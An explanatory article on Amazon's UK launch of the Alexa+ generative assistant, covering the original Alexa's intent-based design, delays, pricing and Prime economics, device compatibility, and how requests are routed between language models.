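# Alexa+ in the UK: Amazon's launch of its generative AI assistant

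## Alexa before March 2026 and what Amazon launched in the UK

Alexa+ is a voice assistant that Amazon built on large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It succeeds the older Alexa, which people in Britain have used since 2016, mostly through Amazon's Echo speakers, to play music, set timers, check the weather and switch on lights. Amazon opened Alexa+ to UK customers on 19 March 2026, after launching it in the US, Canada and Mexico. Italy became the second European country to get it on 15 April, according to Amazon's (2026) list of launch dates.

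Alexa was already widely used in the UK before the launch. Amazon reported 114 billion UK interactions over three years, or roughly 104 million a day, in its launch statement, but did not define an interaction. Only a small share of users could switch to Alexa+ at first. Amazon planned to invite "hundreds of thousands" of customers in the first weeks through Early Access, a trial period before full release. Buyers of certain new Echo models could join without waiting for an invitation.

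During Early Access, Alexa+ is free for everyone Amazon admits, with or without Prime, Amazon's paid membership. Once Early Access ends, it will remain free for Prime members and cost everyone else £19.99 a month.

Reports also differ by a day on when the service began. Expert Reviews' *Alexa+ arrives in the UK* (2026) gives 18 March, while Amazon's list and Engadget's *Alexa+ launches in the UK* give 19 March. Amazon first published its list on 18 March, which may explain the earlier date.

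### Smart speakers, wake words and language models

A smart speaker is a voice-operated loudspeaker with microphones and an internet connection. The first Echo that Amazon sold in Britain had seven microphones to pick up a voice from across a room while music was playing. According to Amazon's press release for that model (Amazon, 2016), software on the device checks incoming sound for a wake word, usually "Alexa". When it detects the word, a ring of light on the speaker turns blue and the device starts streaming the request to Amazon's data centres, where other software works out what was said and how to respond.

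A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on a very large amount of text to interpret what people write or say and compose its own replies. Modern training sets contain trillions of tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a word. Composing replies was new for Alexa. *Amazon unveils its long-awaited AI version of the Alexa voice assistant* (Day and Gurman, 2025) reported that the older software retrieved prewritten replies from a database.

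### How the original Alexa handled a command

*How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI* (Goldman, 2024) draws on interviews with more than a dozen former employees. They described the original Alexa as a collection of small machine learning models and thousands of hand-written rules that together turned a spoken sentence into an action.

When a user told Alexa to "turn on bedroom lamp two", speech recognition software converted the sound into text. Other software then searched the text for an intent, the action the user wanted, and for slots, the details that the action needed. The intent here is to switch something on, and the one slot is the device, "bedroom lamp two". Amazon's engineers modelled this on the way one program calls another. *Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) compares the intent to a function and the slots to its parameters. With a made-up function name, the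 command could be written as TurnOn(device = "bedroom lamp two"). Other companies used much the same scheme. *Snips Voice Platform* (2018) describes another voice assistant, in which the corresponding intent is SwitchLightOn, with a slot for the room.

To find the intent, the software assigned the whole sentence to one of a finite set of classes, which is how *Spoken Language Understanding for Conversational AI* (2022), a survey of the field, defines intent detection. For slot filling, it labelled each word as beginning a slot, continuing one or lying outside all of them. In the lamp command, "turn" and "on" are outside any slot, "bedroom" begins the device slot, and "lamp" and "two" continue it.

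Before these two steps, most systems of the time assigned the sentence to a domain, such as music, calendar or smart home, and then considered only the intents within that domain. Kim, Lee and Stratos (2018) pointed out in *OneNet* that a mistake in the first step carries over to all the later ones. For example, if the software assigns "make it cooler in the bedroom" to music, the later steps can't select the intent that adjusts the thermostat.

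People defined the classes. In the example in Amazon's *Create the Interaction Model for Your Skill*, a developer who wanted Alexa to plan trips would define an intent called PlanMyTrip, with slots for the two cities and the date, and then write phrases a customer might use, such as "i want to visit" followed by a city. Amazon's software built two recognisers from those phrases. One matched the phrases exactly and guaranteed that each would work. The other was a statistical model that made a best guess about similar sentences, so Alexa could handle some variation, but not sentences very different from the samples. Accounts of the old assistants sometimes leave out the statistical model. Automated's *Daniel Rausch on How Alexa Was Rebuilt for the AI Era* (2026), a podcast interview with the Amazon executive in charge of Alexa, introduces them as products of rules, scripted responses and carefully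 designed commands.

Sorting sentences into known classes was a good design for fixed commands. Someone who asks for "bedroom lamp two" on two nights wants the same lamp both times, and this design will select it.

Alexa handled loose phrasing badly. Someone who says "I can't see a thing in here" in an unlit room has named neither a device nor an action. The software could match that sentence only if a developer had listed it, or one close to it, under the lighting intent. Amazon's *Best Practices for Sample Utterances and Custom Slot Type Values* warns developers that a feature's usability depends directly on how well the sample phrases represent real speech. Developers can keep adding samples, but they can't list every way a person might phrase a request.

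A related limit affected follow-up questions. The original Alexa could hold a short exchange only to complete a request it had already classified. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks for a cab. Alexa asks where to, the customer answers "Portland", and Alexa checks that this means Portland, Oregon. Amazon's developer guide ties each such conversation to one intent, and the conversation continues until the necessary slots are filled and confirmed. If the customer then asks, "and what's the weather like there?", that is a new intent, and "there" can't fill its city slot unless the software has kept the earlier answer and connects the two. Developers could write code for particular cases of this kind, but the system could not handle them in general. Kumar and colleagues acknowledged the limitations of "having a simple dialogue system".

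Alexa became more awkward to talk to as it grew. Amazon let other companies write add-ons called skills, and had more than 25,000 of them by November 2017. It isolated each one so that a poor skill could not spoil Alexa's own functions. Customers had to enable a skill before they could give it a command in a single sentence, and they could not use the built-in functions while it was running. Kumar and colleagues conceded that this made the interaction less natural. Extending the built-in functions was also slow. According to *A Scalable Neural Shortlisting-Reranking Approach for Large-Scale Domain Classification* (2018), the domains in assistants of this type shared one scheme of intents and slots, so people had to relabel the training data whenever engineers moved a boundary in it.

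Customers learned which phrases worked. A former Amazon scientist told Goldman that they were "talking in Alexa language", a habit that later became a problem for the engineers who had to replace the system.

### From the first British Echo to Alexa+

Amazon introduced Alexa and the Echo speaker in the US in 2014. On 14 September 2016 it announced that both were coming to the UK, with the speaker priced at £149.99, and the Echo went on sale on 28 September. The UK and Germany were its first markets outside the US, according to City AM's *Amazon’s virtual home assistant Echo comes to the UK*. Amazon suggested short, self-contained commands to British buyers, such as asking whether it would rain tomorrow, asking whether Chelsea had won, or setting an alarm for six in the morning.

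The speakers sold very well, and Amazon counted more than half a billion Alexa devices worldwide by 2023, but how people used them changed little. Day and Gurman reported that shopping by voice largely failed, that other sources of income fell short of Amazon's hopes, and that by late 2022 customers mostly used Alexa for kitchen timers and trivia. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could hold open-ended conversations that Alexa could not.

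In September 2023, Amazon demonstrated a new version of Alexa that addressed faults in the existing one. Dave Limp, then head of its devices business, said "Alexa, let's chat" on stage and talked with it about his football team. Amazon said the new version used an LLM custom-built for voice and connected to hundreds of thousands of devices and services. A customer could ask about a museum and then about its opening hours and exhibits without naming it again, or set up an evening routine of lights, fans and announcements in one spoken sentence. Amazon promised US customers a free preview "soon".

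That preview never reached wide release. One of Goldman's sources said that the software had not met Amazon's own criteria for going ahead. Others said that Amazon's recordings were mostly short commands, so the company had few examples of free conversation to train a model on and its teams had to generate artificial dialogues. A former research scientist put the model's training data at 3 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024. LLMs also sometimes produce confident falsehoods, known as hallucinations, and a model that converses well may still send a wrong instruction to a thermostat. The new Alexa also had to keep doing everything the old one did. A former manager thought Amazon would need to run two systems side by side for a while, and said that the leadership did not want to hear this.

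An Amazon spokesperson called these details dated and disputed several of them, including the claim that the company had put Alexa behind other AI projects. Goldman's sources were all anonymous former employees, so their claims call for some caution, but internal documents that surfaced five months later support the broad picture. *Leaked Amazon documents identify critical flaws in the delayed AI reboot* (Del Rey, 2024) quoted a November 2024 memo in which employees called latency, the delay between a request and the response, "a critical issue". Testers rated their satisfaction with the new version 4.57 out of 7, below Amazon's target of 5.5. The assistant as a whole sometimes got worse when separate teams, such as those for music and the home, adjusted the model for their own purposes. The documents mentioned at least three target dates for an announcement in 2024, the last of them 14 November,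 all of which Amazon had missed. Del Rey cautioned that the documents were a snapshot and that Amazon might already have fixed some of the faults.

Much of the remaining difficulty lay in getting language models to control the existing Alexa software that handled tasks such as turning on lamps. According to a Financial Times report of January 2025, which Thurrott's *Alexa’s Chief Scientist Details Why the Assistant’s AI Overhaul is Taking Time* quotes, software to translate between the two had been "a major obstacle". Day and Gurman add that in internal tests some Alexa devices stopped working after the attempted switch to the new system. The following month, Amazon postponed the release again, to 31 March or later. Tom’s Guide's *Amazon’s AI-enhanced Alexa reportedly delayed again*, citing the Washington Post, attributed the delay partly to the assistant's wrong answers to test questions.

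Amazon nevertheless unveiled the product as Alexa+ in New York on 26 February 2025. Panos Panay, who had succeeded Limp, held what he said was a live conversation with it, and a video showed it booking concert tickets and a restaurant table and texting a babysitter. In its record of the event, Amazon (2025) promised conversation with "no precise 'Alexa' language", which amounts to an admission that customers had needed to word their requests carefully. Amazon had aimed to release a test version in early 2024, so it was about a year late.

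The release was gradual. Fortune (2025) reported that a limited group of US customers would get Alexa+ in March that year, and the American Early Access period then lasted nearly a year. Tens of millions of people joined it, according to Amazon (2026). Early Access began in Canada on 20 November 2025 and in Mexico on 22 January 2026. On 4 February 2026 Panay announced that everyone in the US could use the service, in a post that The Tech Outlook's *Alexa+ now available for everyone in the US* (2026) reproduces. The UK launch came six weeks later. Many Americans had already used the software for months by then, so the main thing left to test was how well it would work with British voices, services and homes.

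## Who can use Alexa+ in the UK, and what it costs

UK customers who buy an eligible new Echo get Alexa+ immediately, while those who already own a compatible device register on Amazon's website and wait for an invitation. At launch, Amazon was promoting four new models designed for Alexa+, with more memory and processing power: the Echo Dot Max and Echo Studio speakers, and the Echo Show 8 and Echo Show 11, which have screens.

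The newest devices are slower to reach Britain. Amazon (2026) announced five more in October, including a bedside clock called Echo Time and the Echo Show 16, which has a 16-inch screen. On 29 October, Wilmot (2026) reported in *Amazon has gone big with its new Echo Show 16* that the Echo Show 16 was on sale only in the US.

The Alexa+ access that comes with a new device goes to the Amazon account that registers it, according to Amazon's *Alexa+ Requirements*, a help page for UK customers. If someone buys an Echo Dot Max for a parent who then registers it, the parent gets the access, not the buyer. The account must be a personal one, with a country and language that Amazon supports. To get Alexa+, a firm with an Echo on its business account would need to factory-reset the speaker and register it to someone's personal account.

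Owners of existing devices can sign up on the website or say "Alexa, upgrade!" to an Echo. Amazon's *Activate and Set Up Alexa+* explains that new users then get a phone notification and a welcome email. The assistant asks for their name and interests, sets up a profile and offers to learn their voice. Other household members can have their own profiles. Some features may arrive later because Amazon is adding them gradually during Early Access.

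### Which devices can run it

Alexa+ runs on most Echo models, so Amazon publishes a list of the exceptions. In the UK version of Amazon's *Compatibility of Alexa+ with Alexa Built-in Devices*, they are:

- Echo, first and second generation
- Echo Show, first and second generation
- Echo Spot, first generation
- Fire TVs (Amazon's televisions and streaming devices) that run version 5 of its Fire OS software
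- tablets that run Fire OS 5, 6 or 7
- the Fire 7 tablet

The Echo that Amazon brought to Britain in 2016 is therefore too old for Alexa+. It will keep working with the original Alexa, even if its owner has Alexa+ on other devices. A family with both this Echo and an Echo Show 8 would have two different assistants that respond to "Alexa".

Press lists of the Echo devices that cannot run Alexa+ differ from Amazon's. T3's *Will your Echo device work with Alexa+?* leaves out the second-generation Echo and adds the first-generation Echo Plus, which is not on Amazon's UK list. Expert Reviews agrees with Amazon that Alexa+ works on the standard Echo from the third generation onwards, and reports that it works on the smaller Echo Dot from the second. Amazon's US list includes the first-generation Dot, but its UK list includes no Dots, probably because the British range began with the second generation.

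Amazon's list should take precedence over T3's for the second-generation Echo. It is less clear whether the Echo Plus is supported, and the simplest way for an owner to check is to try activating Alexa+ on it. T3 also reported at launch that Alexa+ did not yet work on Echo Buds earphones, the Echo Auto for cars or other companies' products with Alexa built in. BGR's *Every Amazon Echo Speaker Compatible With Alexa+*, a US guide, also lists the Echo Hub and Echo Studio as unsupported. For the Studio, that can apply only to older versions, since Amazon built the current one for Alexa+.

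T3 lists four Fire TV devices that work with Alexa+: the Fire TV Stick 4K Select, the second-generation Stick 4K Plus and Stick 4K Max, and the third-generation Fire TV Cube.

### Access through a browser

Amazon promised at the launch that UK customers would "soon" be able to use Alexa+ on a website as well. Expert Reviews expected this within a couple of weeks, but it took four months. *Alexa.com is officially live in the UK* (Wilmot, 2026) reported its arrival on 20 July. Customers can start a conversation on an Echo and continue it on another device, such as a laptop.

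In the US and Canada, people without Prime can also try Alexa+ for free on the website, through a text-only chat with a usage limit. Amazon's UK launch terms did not include this. Amazon's list of countries, updated on 28 October, still described only two ways to join a trial like the UK's: buying a new device or registering a compatible one. Browser access in the UK therefore seems to be an extra for customers already in Early Access, not a third way to join.

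### Whether Early Access is still running

Early Access is probably still running in the UK as of 5 December 2026. In its October update, Amazon listed the UK among the countries in a trial period and gave no end date. The trial could have ended in the five weeks since, but Amazon publicly announced the end of the American and Canadian trials and would probably do the same in the UK.

Canada's trial is the best guide to how a trial ends, but not to when. It lasted 203 days, from 20 November 2025 to 11 June 2026, and a UK trial of that length would have finished on 8 October. Mexico's trial began on 22 January and was still running on 28 October, after 279 days. The American trial lasted nearly a year, and if the UK follows that pattern, Early Access will continue into early 2027.

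On 11 June, Amazon stopped requiring invitations in Canada and opened Alexa+ to everyone. It also added French, according to an announcement updated that day (Amazon, 2025). Prime members kept Alexa+ at no extra cost, and the price for everyone else became C$27.99 a month plus tax. People without Prime or a subscription could use the limited text chat. Prime members who had not joined the trial had to activate Alexa+ on the website or by asking Alexa for the upgrade.

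If Amazon follows the same sequence in Britain, households without Prime would have to join it, pay £19.99 a month for the Alexa+ Standard plan, or give up Alexa+ on their speakers. Amazon promises on its UK help page not to charge trial users automatically when Early Access ends. People who sign up for the Standard plan or join Prime through Alexa get Alexa+ automatically, but those who join Prime through another Amazon service have to activate it separately.

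### What the price means

Alexa+ on its own would cost £239.88 a year at £19.99 a month. Prime costs £95 a year or £8.99 a month, with discounts for students and people aged 18 to 24. Business Quarter's *Amazon expands Prime through Shell partnership* (2026) gives the same standard prices on 5 December. They have not changed since September 2022. Fortune's *Amazon Prime fees are going up in Europe, citing rising costs* (2022) reported that month's increase in the annual fee from £79.

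A year of Alexa+ on its own costs about two and a half times as much as a year of Prime, which includes it. Prime costs £107.88 a year when paid monthly, so even someone who wants only Alexa+ would save £11 a month by joining Prime instead. Ellis, in *'Tough night for Chelsea, mate'*, also saw little reason at the launch to pay for Alexa+ separately.

Amazon has not explained in its announcements why it set the price so high. It says only that Alexa+ is a Prime benefit that makes the membership better value. Any explanation of the price is therefore inference, though some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

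The £19.99 monthly price is unlikely to reflect what it costs Amazon to run Alexa+ for a typical household. Prime members in the US get the same unlimited use as people who pay for the subscription separately. If an average household cost Amazon close to £19.99 a month, the company would lose money on every British Prime member who used Alexa+, even before counting delivery costs.

More plausibly, Amazon wants people to join Prime and expects few to buy the subscription. Marketing researchers call an option like this a decoy, because few people choose it but it makes the alternative look like a bargain. The price also lets Amazon tell Prime members they are getting a free extra worth nearly £240 a year. The American price of $19.99 is almost exactly what OpenAI charged for ChatGPT Plus at its launch in 2023, which may encourage customers to value Alexa+ like a leading chatbot.

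Amazon's terms in India support this reading. Only the full Prime membership there includes Alexa+. Members on the cheaper plans, Prime Lite and Prime Shopping Edition, will lose it after the trial unless they pay separately, which gives them a reason to upgrade.

The terms in other countries follow the same pattern as in the UK, according to Amazon's October list and its US announcements. Full Prime members pay nothing extra in every country.

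| Country | Early Access began | Status at the end of October 2026 | Monthly price without Prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | March 2025 | Open to all since 4 February 2026 | $19.99 |
| Canada | 20 November 2025 | Open to all since 11 June 2026 | C$27.99 plus tax |
| Mexico | 22 January 2026 | Early Access | 399 pesos |
| UK | 19 March 2026 | Early Access | £19.99 |
| Italy | 15 April 2026 | Early Access | €22.99 |
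| Spain | 23 April 2026 | Early Access | €22.99 |
| Germany and Austria | 7 May 2026 | Early Access | €22.99 |
| France | 26 May 2026 | Early Access | €22.99 |
| Brazil | 18 June 2026 | Early Access | R$99.90 |
| Australia | 6 August 2026 | Early Access | A$29.99 |
| India | 16 September 2026 | Early Access | ₹2,000 |
| Japan | 29 October 2026 | Early Access | ¥3,000 |

The subscription in Brazil also includes two terabytes of photo storage, while Amazon lists only Alexa+ for the other countries.

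People in the US have also been able to use Alexa+ for free on Fire TV devices since 19 August 2026, as Moon (2026) reported in *Amazon's Alexa+ AI assistant is now free*. They don't need Prime, and the offer includes Hisense and Panasonic models, according to TechRadar's *Alexa+ is now free to use on Fire TV devices*. Amazon advertises conversational search and smart home controls as features. The offer applies only to the US, so a British household with a Fire TV still needs Early Access to use Alexa+. The offer shows that Amazon will waive the subscription fee where it can benefit in another way, in this case from what people watch and buy on their televisions.

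Alexa+ is free with Prime, so the cost of getting it this way also depends on the Prime fee. Information Age's *Amazon hikes annual Prime membership from $79 to $99* (2026) reports that Amazon raised the annual fee in Australia from A$79 to A$99 in October 2026, two months after Alexa+ arrived there. The timing alone does not show that Alexa+ caused the increase. The same percentage rise in Britain would take Prime to about £119 a year for all members, including those who never use Alexa. That is still half the price of Alexa+ alone.

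### How Alexa+ could make money

Amazon has lost a great deal of money on the devices that run Alexa. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024, citing internal documents, that Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. That figure also covers other products, including Kindle readers and Fire TV. According to the same report, Amazon judged its devices partly by "downstream impact", a measure that credited each device with some of the money its owner later spent elsewhere at Amazon.

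By that measure, an Echo could sell at a loss and still be worth making if it led people to buy more. The original Alexa did this badly, because few customers shopped by voice. Amazon is trying again with Alexa+. If a customer mentions that the kitchen roll is running low, the assistant will suggest a preferred brand and ask for confirmation before ordering. It can also compare products, summarise reviews and watch for price drops.

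Whether this works depends on why voice shopping failed before. If the old Alexa was too clumsy, an assistant that converses better might fix the problem. But people may also dislike buying things they can't see, and better conversation would not help much with that. The Echo Show's screen and the website might help, though a customer already at a laptop can just use Amazon's shop.

Advertising is another possible source of income for Amazon. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in July 2025 that longer conversations with Alexa+ could create opportunities for adverts.

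Alexa+ could also make money for Amazon by persuading people to join Prime or to stay. Suppose, for illustration, that one British member in twenty would cancel without Alexa+. Keeping that person brings in £95 a year, which is £4.75 for each of the twenty members, or about 40p a month. Alexa+ would have to cost Amazon less than that per member to pay for itself through retention alone, and the real limit would be lower because Amazon also has to pay for the deliveries and films.

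Outsiders would find it hard to tell how many people stay in Prime for Alexa+, because membership also includes films and Amazon keeps adding other benefits. The latest is 5p a litre off up to 200 litres of fuel a month at Shell petrol stations until 28 February 2027. Business Quarter puts the maximum saving at £10 a month, more than the £8.99 membership fee. From March 2027, the discount falls to 1p a litre on ordinary fuel and 2p on premium fuel.

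Heavy use could also be a problem for Amazon, because a language model needs more computing power to compose a reply than the old software needed to look one up, and a Prime member pays the same for ten requests as for a thousand. Amazon reports, as signs of success, that American customers talk to Alexa+ more than twice as much as they did to the original Alexa, and that Canadians use it to control their homes 60% more and ask for five times as many recipes. The extra use helps Amazon financially only if it leads to purchases, adverts or memberships.

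The usage figures may also overstate typical use, because people who sign up for a trial are probably keener than average and may talk to a new assistant more in its first months. Self-selection matters less in the US, where Android Authority reported that Amazon moved some Prime members to Alexa+ without asking them. Amazon's broadest claim, from October 2026, is that "hundreds of millions" of customers use "the new Alexa experiences" and talk to Alexa two to three times more. In February it had counted tens of millions in the American trial. "The new Alexa experiences" may include more than Alexa+ on speakers, so the two numbers cannot be used to measure how fast Alexa+ itself has grown.

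Competition limits what Amazon can charge. Google announced in October 2025 that Gemini would replace Google Assistant on its existing home speakers and displays. It made the basic features free but charges for longer, free-flowing conversation, from $10 a month in the US, half the price of Alexa+ there. Apple is rebuilding Siri, and by July 2026 T3 was recommending the public test version of iOS 27, the new iPhone software, partly for what it called "Siri AI". Apple does not charge for iPhone software updates. Someone in Britain who has an iPhone and no Prime membership would need a strong reason to pay £19.99 a month for another assistant, although Amazon already has speakers in people's kitchens.

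### How many people use Alexa in Britain

Amazon's figures leave little doubt that Alexa is popular in Britain, but it is hard to tell from them how many people use it. The largest figure, 114 billion interactions over three years, averages between three and four a day for each of the UK's roughly 28 million households. If half of those households use Alexa, they average about seven a day each, which is believable for a family that plays music, sets timers and switches lights on and off.

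Amazon counted just over 20 billion interactions in Canada over three years, and nearly 30 billion in Japan. Per person, the British figure is more than three times the Canadian one and nearly seven times the Japanese one. Britons may own more Echos and use them more. Amazon may also have counted differently in each country, which can't be checked without its definition of an interaction.

Japan's figures give some idea of what the total contains. Over the past year, Amazon counted 2.6 billion smart home actions, 410 million questions and 270 million weather checks there, together about a third of an average year's interactions in Japan. Music, alarms and timers could account for much of the rest. Questions, the kind of use that a language model should improve most, are only a small part. If British habits are similar, most of the 114 billion interactions were short commands that the original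 Alexa could already handle.

Amazon also reports that people in the UK have connected 56 million smart home devices, such as light bulbs, plugs and thermostats, to Alexa. That averages two per household, but some homes have dozens, and people who only listen to the radio on an Echo aren't counted. People who have already connected their lights and heating have more to gain from Alexa+ because it can understand remarks like "it's dark".

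Press coverage has presented another Amazon figure, that 52% "have tried" an Echo, as a claim that more than half of households have one. But people can try a friend's Echo without owning one, a family may share a single speaker, and some people who tried an Echo years ago will have stopped using it. Ownership could therefore be well below half of households, and some of the Echos still in use are first- and second-generation models that cannot run Alexa+.

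## How Alexa+ turns a spoken request into an answer

"Alexa, set a timer for ten minutes" and "Alexa, plan a vegetarian dinner for six" both reach Amazon through an Echo's microphones and a wake word, but they require very different amounts of work. Setting the timer requires one number, while planning the dinner requires a language model that can write a menu and satisfy several conditions at once.

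Amazon has explained much of what happens between the request and the answer, most fully in a talk that three employees gave at re:Invent 2025, the yearly conference of its cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Kazuya published a machine-made transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. It has some errors but is clear on most points. Amazon has not published the exact order of the middle steps, so the order in this table is inferred from how engineers usually build such systems.

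| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can fail | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake word detection | Sound from the room | A signal to start streaming | The word comes from a television, or noise hides it | Amazon describes it |
| Speech recognition | Streamed speech | Text, or numbers that represent the speech | Misheard words, or a pause that looks like the end | Amazon describes parts of it |
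| Choice of model | The request and its context | One or more models to do the work | A weak model gets a hard request | Amazon confirms it but not the method |
| Choice of action | The request and a list of available tools | An instruction, such as "create a reminder" | The wrong tool, or a lamp that does not exist | Amazon describes it |
| Retrieval of live data | A query | Current facts, such as a forecast | Old, missing or irrelevant material | Amazon describes it in outline |
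| Writing the reply | The request, context and retrieved facts | Text | Invented or misread facts | Amazon describes it in outline |
| Speech synthesis | The reply | Sound | A late start or a mispronounced name | Amazon describes parts of it |

### What the Echo does itself

Like the first British model, a current Echo listens for the wake word locally and streams speech to Amazon only after detecting that word. The AZ3 and AZ3 Pro chips in the newest models also process speech, sound and images on the device, according to AWS's *Next-Generation Personal Assistant*, though AWS does not list the exact tasks. Separating a voice from background music is probably one of them.

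Alexa+ may also work out whether someone is talking to it. Amazon Science's *Alexa unveils new speech recognition, text-to-speech technologies* describes a feature for Echos with cameras that combines images and sound to tell whether a person is addressing Alexa or somebody else in the room. The user can look at the screen instead of repeating the wake word. AWS also describes Omnisense, which combines signals from several sensors so that, for example, a morning routine can start when a particular person walks in.

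The large language models run in Amazon's data centres, so a newer Echo should not produce a better dinner menu than an older compatible one, though it may pick up speech better and react sooner. Neither device can produce a menu if the broadband fails.

Amazon's servers start work before the user finishes speaking. Luu Tran, one of the engineers who gave the talk, said that the wake word alone prompts the system to look up the device's time zone and the customer's account, in case the request is about the weather. If the next words are "let me know when", the system can start looking for a reminder tool.

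### Recognising speech and the end of a sentence

In the usual design, one model transcribes the speech, a language model writes a reply to the transcript, and a third model reads the reply aloud, as SiliconANGLE's *Amazon debuts new Amazon Nova Sonic voice model* (2025) explains. The transcript loses the speaker's tone of voice, and a mistake in it affects every later step. For example, if the first model transcribes "six" as "sixteen", the language model may write a menu for the wrong number of guests.

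Nova Sonic, which Amazon released in April 2025, handles speech and text in a single model. Amazon says in its technical report that the model can adapt its voice to the user's tone and cope with interruptions. Alexa+ uses only parts of Nova Sonic. VentureBeat identifies them as the speech synthesiser and the speech encoder, which turns sound into numbers that a model can process. Amazon has not explained how it connects these parts to the language models, so Alexa+ may still produce a transcript in between. The adaptation of Alexa+ to British accents is separate work.

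The software also has to decide when the user has finished speaking. Someone who pauses after "plan a vegetarian dinner for..." may still be counting guests. Replying too early interrupts the user, but waiting for a long silence makes every exchange feel slow. People leave gaps of only about 200 milliseconds between turns in conversation. Li, Emelin and colleagues (2026) use this figure in *RouterWorld* to argue that delays of several seconds spoil a spoken exchange.

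Silence alone doesn't reliably show that someone has finished speaking, because people pause in the middle of sentences. In *Turn-taking and backchannel prediction with acoustic and large language model fusion*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) combined a model of the sound with a language model that assessed the words. In tests on Switchboard, a collection of recorded conversations between people, the combination was better than models that used only sound or only words at predicting when the speaker would change and when a listener would say something like "mm-hm". The paper is on Amazon's research site, but Amazon has not said whether Alexa+ uses the method. According to AWS, developers can adjust turn-taking in Nova Sonic's successor, which suggests that no single setting suits every conversation.

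### Choosing what to do

Alexa+ carries out tasks through what Amazon calls experts. *Amazon's Next-Gen Voice Assistant* defines them as groups of systems, APIs and instructions. An API is a defined way for one program to request something from another. A language model picks the expert, then picks one of its APIs, then fills in the details.

In the talk, Sai Rupanagudi, who leads the product team for Alexa's AI, gave the example of a user asking to be notified if a dog called Daisy had not been fed by noon. Experts for notifications, reminders and calendars could all plausibly handle that request. Once the model has chosen one, it needs the right API, the time, the condition, how often to check and the message's wording. Tran thought choosing the expert was probably the hardest and most important step, because the system can rarely recover from a wrong choice.

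Small error rates add up over such a sequence. If a request needs four correct choices and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, about one request in thirteen will fail.

The engineers first tried showing the model examples of requests with the correct API calls. This helped initially, but accuracy fell as they added more examples to fix individual bugs, because the model followed particular examples too closely or missed what mattered in a crowded prompt. For example, a list of the lamps in a house helps with "turn on the lights" but gets in the way of "play some music". This may explain the complaint in Amazon's leaked 2024 documents that one team's changes made the assistant worse elsewhere. The engineers removed many of the examples and redesigned the APIs so that their names and structure made their purpose clear.

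### How the router picks a model

In its February 2025 account of the new architecture, Amazon said that Alexa+ has a routing system that matches each request with the best model on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that hosts language models from Amazon and other companies and lets a program use any of them. These models include Amazon's own Nova models and Claude, from the AI company Anthropic. Amazon presented the routing system as its solution to the trade-off between speed and accuracy.

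Amazon has not disclosed how the router chooses a model. Routers are often small programs that read a request and predict which model can handle it. *Routing Without Embeddings* (2026) describes one that uses regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. Its median decision time was 2.2 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 19.5 milliseconds for a small language model on a graphics chip, and neither delay would be noticeable in conversation.

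The chosen model takes much longer. Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, estimate the time for a reply as:

time to first token + (number of tokens − 1) × time for each further token

To illustrate the choice with invented figures, suppose a small model takes 0.1 seconds to produce its first token and 5 milliseconds for each one after that, while a large model takes 0.5 seconds and 20 milliseconds. Setting a timer might take 20 tokens of instructions, which the small model produces in 0.2 seconds and the large one in 0.9. Both will get it right, so the small model is the better choice because it is faster.

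A dinner plan of 400 tokens would take the small model 2.1 seconds and the large one 8.5. The large model may be worth the wait here, because a weaker one could easily put Parmesan, which contains animal rennet, on a vegetarian menu. The user would also wait only about 0.9 seconds in this example to hear the plan begin, because Alexa+ can start talking once the first sentence is ready. Reading the whole plan aloud would take around two minutes, so the large model would finish writing long before Alexa+ finished speaking.

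*RouterWorld* tested how well routers make this choice. The researchers ran seven models of very different sizes on the same questions, which they had reworded to resemble what people ask an assistant. Reply times ranged from about 200 milliseconds to more than seven seconds. Another language model marked the answers, and in a check on 150 of them it agreed with the majority of six human experts 92% of the time. The results for some of the methods were:

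| How the model was chosen | Correct answers | Picked the fastest model that answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Always the largest | 89.1% | 9.1% |
| Always the smallest | 33.2% | 26.6% |
| At random | 47.6% | 12.8% |
| Router trained on every model's results | 54.2% | 39.6% |
| Same router, trained on one model's result per question | 84.6% | 15.9% |

The router in the fourth row was the best of the 13 methods at finding the fastest correct model, but nearly half its answers were wrong. Most households would prefer the slower router in the last row. Li and colleagues consider that router too cautious because it often uses a slow model when a fast one would do, which is expensive at Amazon's scale.

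The last row is also closer to the position of a company running a real service, which normally sees only the answer it gave, not the ones its other models would have produced. But the percentages are not a guide to Alexa+, because the test did not include Amazon's router, and Claude marked the answers but was not one of the seven models the routers could choose. Some of the questions were also about mathematics and programming, and small models should do much better on requests to set timers or control lamps.

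Two other findings complicate the rule of using small models for easy requests and large ones for hard requests. In about 27% of cases, small models took longer than larger ones because they wrote more. On multi-step tasks, stronger models often needed far fewer steps, which could offset their slower speed. A large model might therefore be both better and faster for planning a dinner when the task also involves checking a calendar and filling a shopping basket.

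Tran described how Amazon sometimes runs a fast model and a more accurate one on the same request at the same time. The system starts acting on the fast model's choice. If the accurate model makes the same choice, the system has saved time, and if not, it discards the early work. This is safe only for actions that do no harm or that the system can undo, so it would suit looking up recipes but not ordering the ingredients. It also uses more computing power. Amazon could also compare the two models' answers to train its router, though Tran did not mention this.

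Some requests need no language model at all. Amazon uses smaller, purpose-built models for simple cases, and Tran's example was "Alexa, stop".

### Which models do the work

Anthropic's *Claude and Alexa+* confirms that Claude helps power the assistant through Bedrock, but the companies have not published how they divide the work. In 2025, CNBC's sources said Claude handled most of the complex tasks. Amazon called this claim "false", according to NBC Miami's *Amazon's most powerful new Alexa features being powered by Anthropic's AI*.

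Later reports suggest that Claude handled enough Alexa+ requests to be expensive for Amazon. In July 2026, Business Insider obtained internal documents showing that Amazon was moving requests from Claude to its own models. TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026) dates the documents to between late 2025 and early 2026, and adds that Amazon was reusing stored results and giving more fixed replies to avoid unnecessary computing. The UK launch came just after that period, so British customers have probably had the cheaper setup from the start. Amazon's UK announcement mentions Bedrock but names no models.

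The News International's *AI's new metric* (2026) describes Amazon's models as weaker than Anthropic's. The difference matters little for setting a timer but could matter for planning dinner. The article also points out that a cheap model can cost more overall if it needs several attempts.

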